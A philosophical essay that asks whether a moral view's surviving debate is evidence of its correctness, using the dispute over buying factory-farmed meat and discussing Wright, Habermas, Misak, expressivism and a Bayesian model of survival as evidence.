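# Does surviving debate show that a moral view is correct?

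## The question and the ideas it rests on

Moral philosophy proceeds largely by argument and counter-argument. Someone defends a claim, critics raise objections, the defender answers them or amends the claim, and the exchange goes on, sometimes for centuries. A view that comes through a long exchange of this sort gains standing, and people often treat its record as a reason to believe it. Spelled out, the reasoning is:

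1. Able critics with many different outlooks have put their objections to a moral view.
2. The view's defenders have replied, and people who have heard both sides still judge it acceptable.
3. So the view is probably correct.

A view that meets the first two conditions has survived debate. A moral view is "correct" if it is the right one to hold. The word is deliberately loose because theories differ on what makes a view right. The open question is whether the first two lines establish the conclusion, or even make it probable.

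In many fields, one could test whether the views that survive debate tend to be correct. If a panel of doctors argues over diagnoses, someone can look at the biopsies afterwards and count how often the winning diagnosis was right. The biopsies supply ground truth, meaning an answer known independently of the debate. Moral questions have no comparable check, so nobody can count how often the surviving views are correct. The same difficulty applies to proposals to have AI systems debate each other in the hope that the true side wins.

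The rival interpretation of the same record is that survival shows only that a view is defensible, meaning that people can keep arguing for it without anyone refuting it, whether or not it is correct. *You Can Make An Argument For Anything* (2018), a Current Affairs magazine essay, gives the popular version of this view. It says that people can find something that sounds like an argument for nearly any act, however heinous, and that a very weak argument may sound strong. One could reply that this is why able critics matter, because they see through arguments that fool everyone else.

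That answer is less comforting if the experts have the same weakness. In *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought*, Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2016) argue that rationalization probably pervades philosophers' moral thinking too. In their sense, a person rationalizes when something with little bearing on the truth, such as self-interest, makes them favour a conclusion and then biases their search for reasons. Part of the evidence comes from two studies by Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012, 2015), summarised in Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2018), in which professional philosophers and comparison groups judged moral dilemmas and then said which moral principles they accepted. The order and framing of the dilemmas swayed the philosophers as much as the other groups. The philosophers were also at least as likely to endorse, afterwards, a principle that made their manipulated judgments look reasonable.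 So training seems to help people defend the view they already hold without making that view more likely to be correct. These experiments tested people reasoning alone, though, and a debate includes an opponent with a strong motive to find flaws.

### A test case: buying meat from factory farms

Norcross (2004), in *Puppies, Pigs, and People*, argues that it is wrong to buy meat, here including farmed fish, from factory farms, which raise animals in intensive confinement. In his example, a man named Fred can no longer taste chocolate properly after a head injury. Fred learns that puppies under prolonged, severe stress produce a (fictional) hormone that would restore the taste. So he keeps twenty-six puppies in small cages in his basement, mutilates them without anaesthetic and butchers them at six months. Nearly everyone will find his behaviour abominable, even though he is no sadist and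 would gladly use a painless method if there were one. Norcross finds no morally relevant difference between Fred and a person who knows how factory farms treat animals and buys the meat for its taste.

Philosophers have not converged on the subject. Bourget and Chalmers's *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey* reports the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers, including on whether it is permissible to eat animals and animal products in ordinary circumstances. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 48% accept or lean towards the view that eating both is permissible, 26% that eating animal products is permissible but eating animals is not, and 18% that eating neither is. This question is broader than the claim about factory farms. Someone can approve of meat from a humane farm and still agree with Norcross, so the 48% probably overstates the opposition to him. Even so, able people on both sides know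 the standard objections and have not changed their minds. The claim and its denial have both survived debate. Unless correctness varies from person to person, they cannot both be correct, so survival does not guarantee correctness. Whether a view that survives is probably correct is harder to assess, and depends a good deal on what sort of objections it has survived.

### Factual, logical and evaluative objections

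Budolfson (2015), in *Is It Wrong to Eat Meat from Factory Farms?*, describes how arguments in practical ethics usually proceed. A philosopher sets out the relevant facts, proposes an ethical principle and draws a conclusion. Critics then reply that the facts are wrong, that the principle is mistaken, or that the conclusion does not follow. Objections to the claim about factory farms fall into roughly the same three groups, if the third also includes inconsistency with other things the defender says.

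Factual objections are about what the world is like. One is that fish do not feel pain, so the argument from suffering does not apply to fish farms. *Fish welfare in a changing world* (Rey Planellas, Saraiva and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence. Some fish have nerve endings that respond to heat, pressure and harmful chemicals much as those of mammals do. Fish injected with an irritant such as acetic acid may breathe faster and stop feeding, and painkillers reduce these effects, more so at higher doses. Fish also learn to fear a light or sound that comes before an electric shock. Sceptics answer that fish lack anything equivalent to the mammalian cerebral cortex, which they consider essential for conscious pain. Rey Planellas, Saraiva and colleagues dispute this on anatomical grounds but concede that very few of the studies have been replicated across species. Among the philosophers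 in the PhilPapers survey, 65% accept or lean towards the view that some fish are conscious and 15% reject or lean against it. The question is hard and may remain so for a long time, but people can work on it without having an opinion about ethics.

Another factual objection is that a single buyer changes nothing, because the industry is too large to respond to one person's choice. Norcross replies that the expected effect of stopping is the same as if the industry responded to every customer. Suppose each chicken eater eats 25 birds a year, and producers cut back only when 10,000 people have stopped buying. One person who stops then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of triggering the cut, which spares 10,000 × 25 = 250,000 birds a year. The expected saving is 250,000 ÷ 10,000 = 25 birds a year. Norcross admits that 10,000 is a guess, but the expected saving doesn't depend on it, because with a threshold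 of *n* people the chance is 1/*n* and the saving is 25*n*.

The argument still assumes that the chance is 1/*n*, which Budolfson denies. He argues that waste and slack at each link of the supply chain absorb small changes in demand, and that many ranchers raise as many cattle as their land and budget allow, regardless of marginal changes in price. On his account, the expected effect of one person's purchases is close to zero, perhaps even over a lifetime. This disagreement is about how supply chains transmit information, and better data on them could in principle settle it.

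In his second answer, Norcross imagines a restaurant dessert that depends on the puppy hormone, supplied by an industry far too big to respond to one diner. He says a decent person who knew this still would not order it. Supply-chain data can't settle whether he is right, but if he is, buying can be wrong even when it makes no difference, and the data matter much less.

A logical objection to a moral view is that the argument's conclusion doesn't follow or that the view conflicts with its holder's other beliefs. Norcross himself challenges meat eaters in this way. He argues that if torturing puppies for the sake of taste is wrong, then supporting factory farming is wrong; torturing puppies for the sake of taste is wrong; therefore supporting factory farming is wrong. The argument is valid, but Norcross points out that someone who is certain that buying meat is fine can reject the conclusion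 and infer that torturing puppies for taste isn't wrong either. He calls this "the Texan's modus tollens", after the logicians' name for reasoning from "if A then B" and "not B" to "not A". People have given him this reply when he presented the argument, and have attributed their own reluctance to farm puppies to sentiment.

The logic establishes only that three statements cannot all be true: that the two practices are morally on a par, that Fred acts wrongly, and that the meat buyer does not. The Texan and Norcross both hold consistent positions. So does anyone who denies that the two practices are on a par, though that person has to name a difference between them and explain why it matters. A critic can therefore show, without any moral premise, that a set of beliefs is inconsistent, but not which belief to give up.

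Evaluative objections dispute what matters and how much. The obvious one here is that animal suffering counts for less than human suffering. Its defenders usually appeal to rationality, arguing that humans reflect on right and wrong and animals do not. The standard reply, called the argument from marginal cases, is that infants and people with severe cognitive disabilities do not do this either, and hardly anyone wants to treat them as we treat pigs. The philosopher Carl Cohen, whom Norcross quotes, answers that the capacity belongs to humans as a kind and is not a test each person must pass. Norcross finds this absurd. Even if men were better with numbers on average, he says, that would be no reason to hire an innumerate man as an accountant over a woman with a gift for mathematics. He adds that the ability to reason about morality makes a being responsible for what it does, but does not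 by itself make its pain count for more.

Norcross may well have the stronger argument in this exchange. But every argument in it rests on a further moral judgment, for instance that an individual's own traits matter and the traits of its kind do not. No experiment or proof would show that a person who rejects that judgment is mistaken. Rey Planellas and colleagues make the same point about biology when they argue that findings about fish welfare do not determine how anyone should act without an ethical principle.

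Philosophers disagree about how much moral disagreement is ultimately about values. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005), some hold that people largely share their fundamental principles and differ mostly about the non-moral facts. If so, most objections to a moral view could in the end be checked. The encyclopedia's *Moral Epistemology* gives a contrary case, in which two people agree that capital punishment has no general deterrent value but disagree about whether it is ever justified, because one thinks it fits certain crimes whatever its consequences. The claim about factory farms seems to involve both sorts of disagreement. Settling the facts about fish and supply chains would probably change some people's minds, but it would not change Cohen's or Norcross's.

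### Three meanings of "no ground truth"

The evaluative objections are therefore the difficult ones, because there is no ground truth to check them against. But "no ground truth" can mean at least three things, and the value of surviving debate may depend on which one applies.

**There is a fact, but no way to look it up.** On this reading, buying factory-farmed meat either is or is not wrong, and people can only argue about which. This is the case if moral realism is right, the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or would agree to. Surviving debate then counts as evidence for a moral view only if the moral facts are somehow connected to the arguments that people find convincing.

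**Moral truth is whatever ideal debate would settle on.** Constructivism is the view that the outcome of a suitable procedure of reasoning or agreement fixes what is morally correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) quotes the philosopher Christine Korsgaard on how this differs from realism. She holds that moral questions have answers because there are correct procedures for reaching them, whereas the sort of realist described above holds that some procedures are correct because they track truths that exist without them. Crispin Wright's related notion of superassertibility applies to a claim that stays justified however much scrutiny anyone adds. Under constructivism, an actual debate can still go wrong, because real critics are tired, partisan and badly informed, and may fail to refute a view that ideal reasoners would not accept.

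**There is no fact.** Two different theories lead to this view. According to expressivism, moral claims express attitudes and do not describe anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* (2007) gives an example from A. J. Ayer, who thought that saying "Stealing money is wrong" amounts to saying "Stealing money!!" in a tone of disapproval. According to error theory, moral claims are meant to be true but none of them is, which is how an atheist sees claims about God.

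An expressivist can say that debate exposes attitudes that rest on false beliefs or conflict with each other. Many modern expressivists will also call a moral claim "true", meaning little more than that they endorse it. An error theorist, however, holds that "it is wrong to buy factory-farmed meat" is untrue no matter how much debate it has survived.

Philosophers are also divided over these positions. In the PhilPapers survey, 62% accept or lean towards moral realism and 26% towards anti-realism. On a more detailed question that allowed multiple answers, 21% endorsed constructivism, 11% expressivism and 5% error theory. The 62% should be interpreted with care because "realism" is also used in a looser sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on moral realism defines it as the view that moral claims purport to report facts and that some of them are true. A constructivist can accept that definition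 while denying that the facts are independent of what reasonable people would agree to.

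## Whether surviving criticism is a sign of moral truth or what moral truth consists in

Suppose that the claim about factory-farmed meat survives every objection anyone raises. It might survive because it is correct, in which case critics never find a decisive flaw because there is none to find. Or its survival might be what makes it correct, if being correct just is being able to withstand any amount of further criticism. People who think that a view survives because it is correct treat survival as a sign, much as a doctor treats a fever as a sign of infection, and they need to explain why the sign is reliable. People who think that survival makes a view correct don't need to explain that, but they have to say how much criticism a view must survive, since nobody thinks that getting through one seminar is enough to make a moral view true.

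### Truth as justification that lasts

Crispin Wright (1995), in *Truth in Ethics*, works out how surviving criticism could make a moral view true. He starts from ordinary assertibility. A claim is assertible for someone when their information justifies it by the standards of the subject matter, but it can still be false. Hoffmann, in *Truth, Superassertability, and Conceivability*, gives the example of sixteenth-century people, many of whom may have been justified in believing that Columbus was the first European to sail the western hemisphere. They were wrong, and better information has since removed the justification.

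A claim is superassertible if some state of information justifies it and it would stay justified however that information were expanded or improved. Even if Norcross's defenders are justified today, their claim is superassertible only if no later finding about fish or supply chains, or argument about the moral status of animals, would remove that justification. Wright suggests that moral truth may simply be superassertibility, so that a moral claim is true when it has a moral justification that would survive any further inquiry.

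Wright contrasts superassertibility with the view of the American pragmatist C. S. Peirce. On Wright's reading, Peirce took truth to be what people would be justified in believing at an ideal limit of enquiry, where they had all the relevant information. Wright suspects that no such limit exists. Superassertibility does not depend on one, because it requires only that the justification hold at each later stage of an investigation that never finishes. Someone's moral view may therefore already be superassertible, though they could not tell this by inspecting the arguments they have.

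One might object that lasting justification is only a very good sort of justification, and that truth is something else. Wright answers with an analogy to identity. Identity is a single concept, but what it consists in varies with the things in question. For material objects it is arguably continuity in space and time, and for the directions of two lines it is the lines being parallel. He thinks truth is similar. A handful of platitudes fix the concept, for instance that to assert something is to present it as true, that "p" is true if and only if p, and that being justified is different from being true. Different properties can fit these platitudes in different subjects. He argues that superassertibility fits them wherever it makes no sense to suppose that there are truths human beings could never recognise. Comedy is his clearest case, since it is hard to see how a joke could be funny if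 people were by nature unable to find it funny. He says many people would think the same about moral qualities.

Hoffmann objects that we can easily conceive of truths that no improvement in our information would reveal, such as how much matter of some kind a black hole contains. This is a good objection to superassertibility as a theory of all truth, but Wright proposes superassertibility only for some subjects, and black holes are not among them. A similar objection in ethics would need an act that is wrong although nobody could ever find out that it is. Some moral theories allow for such acts. If the rightness of an act depends on all its effects on human welfare over the centuries, people may never be able to work out whether it was right. Wright accepts that a theory of this kind, or one that grounds morality in the will of God, could make moral truth impossible for us to discover, so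 his account is not neutral between moral theories.

It is also unclear what it means to "improve" someone's information on a moral question. Harth (2020), who defends the account, points out in *Irresolvable Disagreement, Objectivist Antirealism and Logical Revision* that it would be circular if improvement meant bringing people closer to the moral truth. Harth instead defines it as gaining relevant true beliefs about non-moral matters, dropping false ones, and making the whole set of one's beliefs more coherent. In the meat debate, better data on supply chains would be an improvement, and so would removing a conflict between what someone thinks of Fred and what they think of ordinary shoppers. But the Texan's reply to Norcross illustrates that the conflict can be removed in more than one way, and coherence alone does not favour either of them.

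### Two burdens for the moral realist

A moral realist can agree that correct moral views would survive criticism, but adds that they would survive because they are true. On this view, good moral thinking responds to facts that exist independently of it. Wright compares this kind of thinking to taking a photograph or pressing a key into wax, and argues that anyone who takes the comparison seriously must show two things.

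Disagreement poses one problem for moral realism. If two photographs of the same scene are incompatible, something was wrong with a camera or with the way someone used it. Similarly, leaving vagueness aside, the realist has to show that in every moral disagreement somebody has reasoned badly, missed something or is in some way unfit to judge. Wright accepts that this is often true but doubts that it must be. His examples of disputes that seem to require no such fault include those over sexual morality, mercy-killing and the moral status of animals.

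The other concerns what moral facts explain. The ice on a pond explains why someone believes that the pond is frozen, but also why the goldfish cluster near the bottom, why a person who steps on the surface slips, and why a thermometer placed there reads zero. Wright takes this range of effects as the mark of a fact that is independent of our beliefs about it, and he finds no such range for the fact that someone has a moral obligation. If an obligation explains anything beyond moral beliefs, it seems to do so only because somebody has recognised it.

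Harth develops a fairly good realist answer to disagreement from the work of the philosopher Folke Tersman. Realists need to say only that someone in each disagreement is mistaken, not that anyone is at fault. Two people may start from different moral convictions, and much of their reasoning will be inductive or otherwise fall short of proof, so one of them can reach a false conclusion through no fault of their own. Wright (2021) makes the same distinction in *Alethic pluralism, deflationism, and faultless disagreement*, and allows that a person can blamelessly reach a false opinion through bad luck.

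However, this answer makes survival weaker evidence of truth. If thinkers can reach false moral views through no fault of their own, then equally blameless critics can fail to detect a false view. A realist who attributes much moral disagreement to blameless error therefore has to expect a fair number of false views to survive good debates.

Realists have tried several replies to the question of what moral facts explain. Some identify moral properties with natural ones. For instance, if the wrongness of factory farming just is the needless suffering it causes, then wrongness affects animals as straightforwardly as the ice affects the goldfish. Wright concedes that his argument does not persuade such a realist, though he wonders what the realist would gain that his own account does not already provide. Critics can also dispute the identification, and their objections would probably be evaluative.

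Others reply that it is enough for moral facts to explain moral beliefs. In *Reclaiming Pluralism from the Truth Pluralist*, Misak (2026) adopts this view from the philosopher David Wiggins, who holds that people will come to agree on a true claim under favourable conditions, and that the best explanation of their agreement will involve the claim's being true. Agreement for some other reason does not count. Misak's example is the police officer Derek Chauvin, who knelt on George Floyd's neck until Floyd died. She thinks the best explanation of her belief that this was cruel and racist is that it was cruel and racist. Wright had asked for effects on things other than belief, so this reply amounts to rejecting his demand as too strict. A sceptic might also say that what Chauvin did, together with the moral sensibilities of the people who saw it, explains the belief just as well.

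David Enoch, a realist who thinks that moral facts cannot be reduced to natural ones, accepts that he has to explain why our moral beliefs would match the moral facts. According to Harth, Enoch argues that evolution shaped our moral beliefs in ways that helped the species survive, and that survival is good. The beliefs and the facts would then tend to match even though neither causes the other. Harth objects that this explanation relies on one moral belief, that our survival is good, to show that moral beliefs are reliable. He adds that behaviour that helps a species survive may be morally neutral or even wrong. Even if Enoch is right, his explanation would mostly support broad tendencies in human morality and would give little reason to trust whichever view survives a debate on a specific question, such as fish farming.

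### What everyone affected could accept

Wright leaves open whose standards decide whether a moral claim is justified, and these standards might converge over time or stay local to a culture or period. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas (1998) is more definite in *Communicative Ethics*. In his theory, discourse ethics, a moral norm is valid only if everyone it concerns could agree to it in a rational discussion. Under his principle of universalization, a norm is valid when everyone concerned could accept, jointly and without coercion, the foreseeable consequences and side effects that general compliance with it would have for each person's interests and values. *Habermas and Rawls on an Epistemic Status of the Principles of Justice* (Kędziora, 2019) describes this principle as adding universality and impartiality to the general requirement of agreement.

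The idea comes from Kant, who thought that each person could test a rule by asking whether they could will it for everybody. Habermas thinks that nobody can run this test alone, because people understand themselves and their interests differently, and one person can't reliably imagine how everyone else does. The others have to take part, and they have to agree because the reasons convince them, not because each has bargained for the best deal for themselves.

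Habermas gives agreement a different role in moral claims than in factual ones. Suppose that people in an ideal discussion agree that fish feel pain. Their agreement indicates that fish do, but whether fish feel pain doesn't depend on it. If the same people agree that a norm against fish farming deserves recognition, their agreement helps to make the norm valid. So in the argument about meat, surviving factual objections would be a sign that a view is true, while surviving moral objections would be part of what its correctness consists in. It would be only part, because Habermas also holds that the participants cannot choose what fair argument requires of them, and that moral insight involves discovery as well as construction.

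Real debates rarely include everyone affected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* describes Habermas's early study of public debate in the coffee houses, salons and literary societies of seventeenth- and eighteenth-century Europe. In theory any literate person could join in, but nearly all the participants were educated men with property. A view about wages or the position of women could survive there without facing objections from the people best placed to raise them, so on his account its survival would have done little to make it correct.

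Factory farming raises a more awkward problem because pigs cannot join any discussion. Habermas describes the community of discourse as open to every subject capable of speech and action who has something relevant to contribute. Read literally, this means a norm permitting factory farms could pass the test as long as the human participants accepted its consequences. The pigs' interests would matter only so far as some human took them up. Anyone who agrees with Norcross will object that the pigs' pain already counts, and that this is why the participants ought to care about the pigs.

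### One kind of truth for every subject

Cheryl Misak, a pragmatist in the tradition of Peirce, objects to giving ethics its own kind of truth. She argues that if truth in physics is correspondence with the facts and truth in ethics is superassertibility, people will always be able to say that only the physicist has real truth and the moralist has the next best thing. In *Truth, Politics, Morality*, Misak (2000) proposes instead that a true belief on any subject is one that inquiry could not improve and that experience and argument would not defeat. Inquirers in every subject share this aim, though their methods differ.

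She does not mean that any belief which lasts is true, since it also matters what keeps the belief in place. Peirce thought that people will begin to doubt a belief if they discover that something extraneous to the facts determines it. Misak takes a related example from the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey. A man who believes in hell avoids whatever he thinks would send him there. His caution is useful if hell exists, but if it doesn't, he has merely missed opportunities for enjoyment, however firmly he held the belief. Similarly, the survival of a moral view does not support it if the view lasts because its critics are afraid or its holders profit from it. If Schwitzgebel and Ellis are right about how common rationalization is among philosophers, some views in moral philosophy may have survived in this way.

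On Misak's account, it is hard to distinguish a moral view that survives criticism because it is correct from one that is correct because it survives. A true belief is one that would last, but its lasting counts in its favour only if the best explanation is that things are as the belief represents them. This condition keeps Misak from confusing truth with popularity. It also leaves her with a version of the realist's problem, because she has to say how the truth of a moral claim could explain why anyone believes it.

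### Surviving debate if there are no moral facts

For an expressivist, a moral view survives debate if people keep the attitude it expresses after hearing the objections and dealing with them. There is an argument that this is what we need when deciding how to act, even if it seems a poor substitute for truth. *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* (Clarke-Doane 2026) discusses Timothy Williamson's recent defence of realism, the view that moral words pick out properties that do not depend on our minds, and that we often know truths about them. Clarke-Doane agrees that this realism is easy to establish, but thinks it leaves open the practical question of what to do. Suppose we ought to kill one person to save five, but another community has a word much like "ought" that picks out a slightly different property, according to which one should let the five die. Someone who knew all the facts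 about both properties would still have to decide which to act on. Clarke-Doane thinks we avoid this problem only if we treat the question of what one ought to do as fundamentally the question of what to do, because settling what to do results in an intention.

Wright's main objection to expressivism is about logic. It is irrational to accept that stealing is wrong, and that if stealing is wrong then conniving at stealing is wrong, but to deny that conniving at stealing is wrong. On an analysis Simon Blackburn once proposed, accepting the second claim is roughly approving of people who disapprove of conniving if they disapprove of stealing. Someone who accepts both claims but does not disapprove of conniving therefore only lacks an attitude they would approve of having. Wright objects that this makes the mistake a moral lapse rather than a failure of reason. Expressivists have since offered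 other analyses, and he does not claim to have followed all of them. Until one of them works, an expressivist cannot fully explain why showing that an opponent is inconsistent, as Norcross tries to do with meat eaters, should count against the opponent's view.

An error theorist can still judge some moral claims better than others by a standard other than truth. Hartry Field does this for mathematics, holding that mathematical claims are typically false but useful, because they make it easier to derive conclusions about the physical world and never yield one that would not follow without them. An error theorist about morality might likewise say that the claims that survive debate are the ones worth keeping, perhaps because they help people live together. Wright asks why we should not call claims that meet such a standard true, if we already judge them by it in ordinary moral argument. The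 error theorist's best answer is probably that people ordinarily take their moral claims to be more than useful, although Wright knows of no promising argument that ordinary moral thought is too mistaken for his proposal to rescue it.

### If two opposed views both last for ever

Two opposed moral views might both survive criticism indefinitely. This is a difficulty for people who think such survival makes a view true, but not for realists. Norcross thinks an individual's own traits decide how much its interests count, while Carl Cohen thinks the traits of its kind do. Suppose each side gets every relevant fact right, makes its beliefs as coherent as possible, and is superassertible, meaning that it stays justified whatever information anyone adds. Then "It is wrong to buy factory-farmed meat" and its negation are both superassertible. If moral truth is superassertibility, both are true,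 which is a contradiction.

Wright uses an argument he calls the Simple Deduction to explain why we cannot say that nobody is wrong in such a case. Let P be the disputed claim.

1. You accept P, I deny it, and neither of us is mistaken.
2. Suppose that P is true. Then I am mistaken.
3. By the first line I am not mistaken, so P is not true.
4. But you accept P, so you are mistaken, which contradicts the first line.

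The argument requires only a claim that people can affirm, deny and reason about in the ordinary way. It does not assume that there are moral facts.

One response is to make truth relative, so that a claim can be true from your starting point and false from mine. Wright objects that this changes nothing if I assess your opinion by my own standards, because I still have to call it false. If I assess it by yours, I can call it true, but then we no longer disagree, just as a person in New York who says it is hot doesn't disagree with a person in Scotland who says it is cool.

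Another response is that people who reasoned faultlessly would always eventually agree. Harth regards this as wishful thinking, and the meat debate gives no reason to be more hopeful. He thinks it more plausible that such people would eventually suspend judgment about P. After enough time, each would have good grounds for thinking that no further improvement could resolve the disagreement, and those grounds would undermine their justification for their own side. Neither P nor its negation would then be superassertible.

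This also leads to a contradiction. If a claim is true only when it is superassertible, and neither P nor its negation is superassertible, then neither is true. But in ordinary logic, if P is not true, its negation is.

Wright once hoped to deal with faultless disagreement by adopting intuitionistic logic, a weaker logic in which "A or B" does not always follow from the fact that A and B are not both false. One could then deny that both parties are free of error without saying that one of them in particular has made an error. He has since given this up because each party, simply by holding a view, must still regard the other as mistaken. Harth adds that the contradiction about suspended judgment can be derived in intuitionistic logic too.

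Harth's own solution is a logic with three values, which he would use only for moral claims. A moral claim is true if it is superassertible, false if its negation is superassertible, and indeterminate if neither is. A claim that is not true need not be false, so no contradiction follows when everyone suspends judgment. The drawback is that this logic has no tautologies. Even "Lying is wrong or lying is not wrong" is indeterminate if "Lying is wrong" is, because an "or" statement is indeterminate when both its halves are. Harth also leaves to later work the question of which logic governs arguments that mix moral and factual premises. This is a large gap, because most arguments in practical ethics mix them.

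A more serious weakness is that the third value covers only cases in which neither claim stays justified, while the original difficulty was that both might. Harth rules this out only by arguing that faultless opponents would suspend judgment, and it isn't obvious that they would have to. Someone convinced that a pig's pain matters in its own right may learn that an equally careful person disagrees, see no flaw in their own reasons, and keep believing it. If both sides can ever reasonably do this, two contradictory moral claims can both be superassertible, and adding a third truth value does not prevent that.

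If Harth is right, however, a moral view is not true if an opposing view survives every possible improvement in information. If people remained divided over meat in this way, the claim that buying it is wrong would be neither true nor false. The claim that buying it is not wrong would be indeterminate too. Misak gives another example of a moral question that may have no answer. If she has $1,000 to give away, there may be no truth about whether she should give it to Oxfam, a local food bank or Doctors Without Borders. It would still be right to choose among these three and wrong to give the money to a neo-Nazi party.

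Wright's most recent proposal applies to matters of taste. When one person finds sushi delicious and another finds it disgusting, each can call the other's opinion false only to register disagreement, without implying that the other has made any mistake. He does not say how far this extends into ethics. If it covered the meat debate, both views could survive for ever with neither side at fault, but their survival would give nobody a reason to prefer one to the other. Few people who condemn Fred would accept that they are only registering disagreement when they call his view false.

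### One debate as a sample of all possible criticism

Suppose that someone solves these problems, and that a moral view is true if it would stay justified under every improvement in information. No actual debate can show that a view meets this standard, because a debate tests the view only against the objections its participants thought of, given what they knew at the time. Harth pictures the possible improvements as an endless tree, in which each point is better informed than the one before it. A debate explores a small part of the tree, but the view has to hold up throughout. Habermas similarly says that anyone who claims a statement is true accepts an obligation to defend it against all future objections, while knowing that they may turn out to be wrong.

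Losing a debate does not prove that a moral view is wrong either. The philosopher John Skorupski pointed out that new information could remove a claim's justification and later information could restore it. Harth replies that such a claim can still be superassertible, because it only has to stay justified from some point onwards. Suppose a large study seems to show that fish cannot feel pain, and the case against fish farming loses its justification. If someone finds a serious error in the study ten years later and the case stays justified from then on, it was sound all along, even though its critics deserved to win in the meantime.

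Someone who thinks a moral view is correct because it survives criticism still has to treat its survival in one debate as evidence that it would survive further criticism. A debate among a few like-minded people is a small and unrepresentative sample of the criticism the view would have to face. A realist also has to infer that a view likely to survive is likely to be true, and the possibility of blameless error makes that inference less secure. In both cases, the strength of the evidence depends on how much more likely a correct view was to survive the debate than an incorrect one.

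## How much a survived objection should change one's confidence

John Stuart Mill made the classic case for relying on opinions that have survived criticism. In *On Liberty* (1859), he argues that we may assume an opinion is true, for the purpose of acting on it, only if other people are free to contradict it. He thinks people hold as many sensible opinions as they do because discussion and experience let them correct their mistakes. Someone who has sought objections and answered them therefore has, in his view, a right to trust their own judgment over that of people who haven't. Mill notes that even the Roman Catholic Church listens to a "devil's advocate" before declaring anyone a saint.

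When an opinion has been open to challenge and every attempt to refute it has failed, Mill says we are "far enough from certainty still", though we have done as well as human reason allows. This proved true of one of his own examples, Newton's physics. Mill wrote that people could not feel as sure of it as they did if they weren't free to question it. Physicists kept questioning it, and about fifty years later Einstein's theories began to replace it.

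### Mill's argument in numbers

Mill does not say how much more confident a survived objection should make us. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives an answer if we can supply two figures: how often correct views survive debates of a given kind, and how often incorrect ones do. In terms of odds, the rule is:

odds after surviving = odds before × (chance that a correct view survives ÷ chance that an incorrect view survives)

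Suppose someone is 30% confident that buying factory-farmed meat is wrong, which is odds of 3 to 7. Suppose also that correct views survive 90% of debates like the one they are about to hear, and incorrect views survive 60%. The likelihood ratio is the first survival rate divided by the second, or 90 ÷ 60 = 1.5. If the view survives, multiplying the odds by this ratio gives 4.5 to 7, or about 39% confidence. Similarly, if 300 of 1,000 views are correct, 270 of those survive, along with 420 of the 700 incorrect ones, so 270 of the 690 survivors, or about 39%, are correct.

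The result depends heavily on how often incorrect views survive the objection. If only 10% of them do, correct views are nine times as likely to survive, and confidence rises from 30% to about 79%. If a skilled advocate can help 95% of correct views and 90% of incorrect ones survive, confidence rises only to about 31%. All of these rates are invented for illustration.

| Kind of debate | Correct views that survive | Incorrect views that survive | Likelihood ratio | Confidence after surviving | Confidence after failing |
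|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 39% | 10% |
| Searching | 90% | 10% | 9 | 79% | 5% |
| Skilled advocate | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 31% | 18% |

Mill's point about free discussion follows directly. If nobody may object, every view survives whether or not it is correct, so the ratio is 1 and survival is no evidence that a view is correct. But freedom to object isn't enough. If a skilled advocate can answer critics equally well on behalf of either side, a view's survival should barely change our confidence in it.

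In the ordinary debate, failing changes confidence more than surviving does. Of the 310 views that fail, only 30 are correct, so failing lowers confidence from 30% to about 10%, a drop of 20 points, while surviving raises it by 9. We learn little from a view's survival because most views survive that debate. The two changes have to balance when weighted by their probabilities. A 69% chance of ending at 39% and a 31% chance of ending at 10% average out to the original 30%.

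However, failure is this damaging only if correct views rarely fail, and they may fail fairly often. Mizrahi points out in *Don't Believe the Hype* that a counterexample to a philosophical theory shows only that either the theory or some auxiliary assumption is false, and the defender can reasonably ask which. Correct views also fail because their defenders are tired or inarticulate. If correct views failed 30% of the time in the ordinary debate, failing would lower confidence only to about 24%, and surviving would raise it only to about 33%.

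### Severe tests and the parts of a moral argument

The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo argues in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018) that data support a claim only if the claim has passed a severe test, meaning one that would probably have exposed the claim as false if it were false. Mayo is a critic of Bayesian methods and would not assign a probability of 30% to a moral view. But she and a Bayesian would both want to know how often incorrect views survive. The searching debate is a severe test because 90% of incorrect views fail it. Only 10% fail in the debate with the skilled advocate, so surviving it gives a view very little support.

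A single debate can test one part of a moral view severely and another part hardly at all. Suppose the argument against buying farmed fish needs the factual premise that fish feel pain and the evaluative premise that their pain matters enough to make buying them wrong. Someone who is 60% confident of the first and 50% confident of the second, and who thinks the two are unrelated, should be 30% confident that both are true. Now suppose critics attack the factual premise with all the available biological evidence, and it survives, a result nine times as likely if the premise is true as if it is false. Confidence in that premise should rise from 60% to about 93%, but confidence that both premises are true should rise only to about 47%. Further biological evidence can't raise it above 50%, because the person is still only 50% confident of the evaluative premise.

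A moral view can therefore gain a good deal of support by surviving factual objections, but only up to the limit set by its evaluative premise. Support can go beyond that limit only if the premise itself survives objections that would probably have defeated it if it were incorrect. It is hard to know whether any objection to the premise meets that condition. For example, Norcross and Carl Cohen can each answer the other on the moral status of animals without contradicting themselves, though presumably at least one of them is wrong.

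### Why nobody can measure the ratio

To replace the invented rates with real ones, someone would first have to know which moral views in a sample are incorrect, and then count how many of those had survived debate. Philosophers have discussed this difficulty mostly in connection with intuitions, the judgments people make about particular cases such as Fred and his puppies.

Cummins (1998), in *Reflections on reflective equilibrium*, compares the use of intuitions in philosophy with the use of observations in science. Irikefe's *The Calibration Challenge to Philosophical Intuitions* sets out the resulting argument. When Galileo reported mountains on the moon, his opponents could fairly ask whether the telescope had produced them. Cummins says the right response was to calibrate the telescope by pointing it at things whose size, shape and distance people already knew, and seeing what distortions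 it introduced. Calibrating moral intuitions would require access to the moral facts that doesn't come from intuitions or any other uncalibrated source. Cummins thinks only a fully worked-out theory of the subject could provide this. But anyone who had such a theory could consult it instead of their intuitions, so he concludes that we can calibrate philosophical intuition only when we no longer need it.

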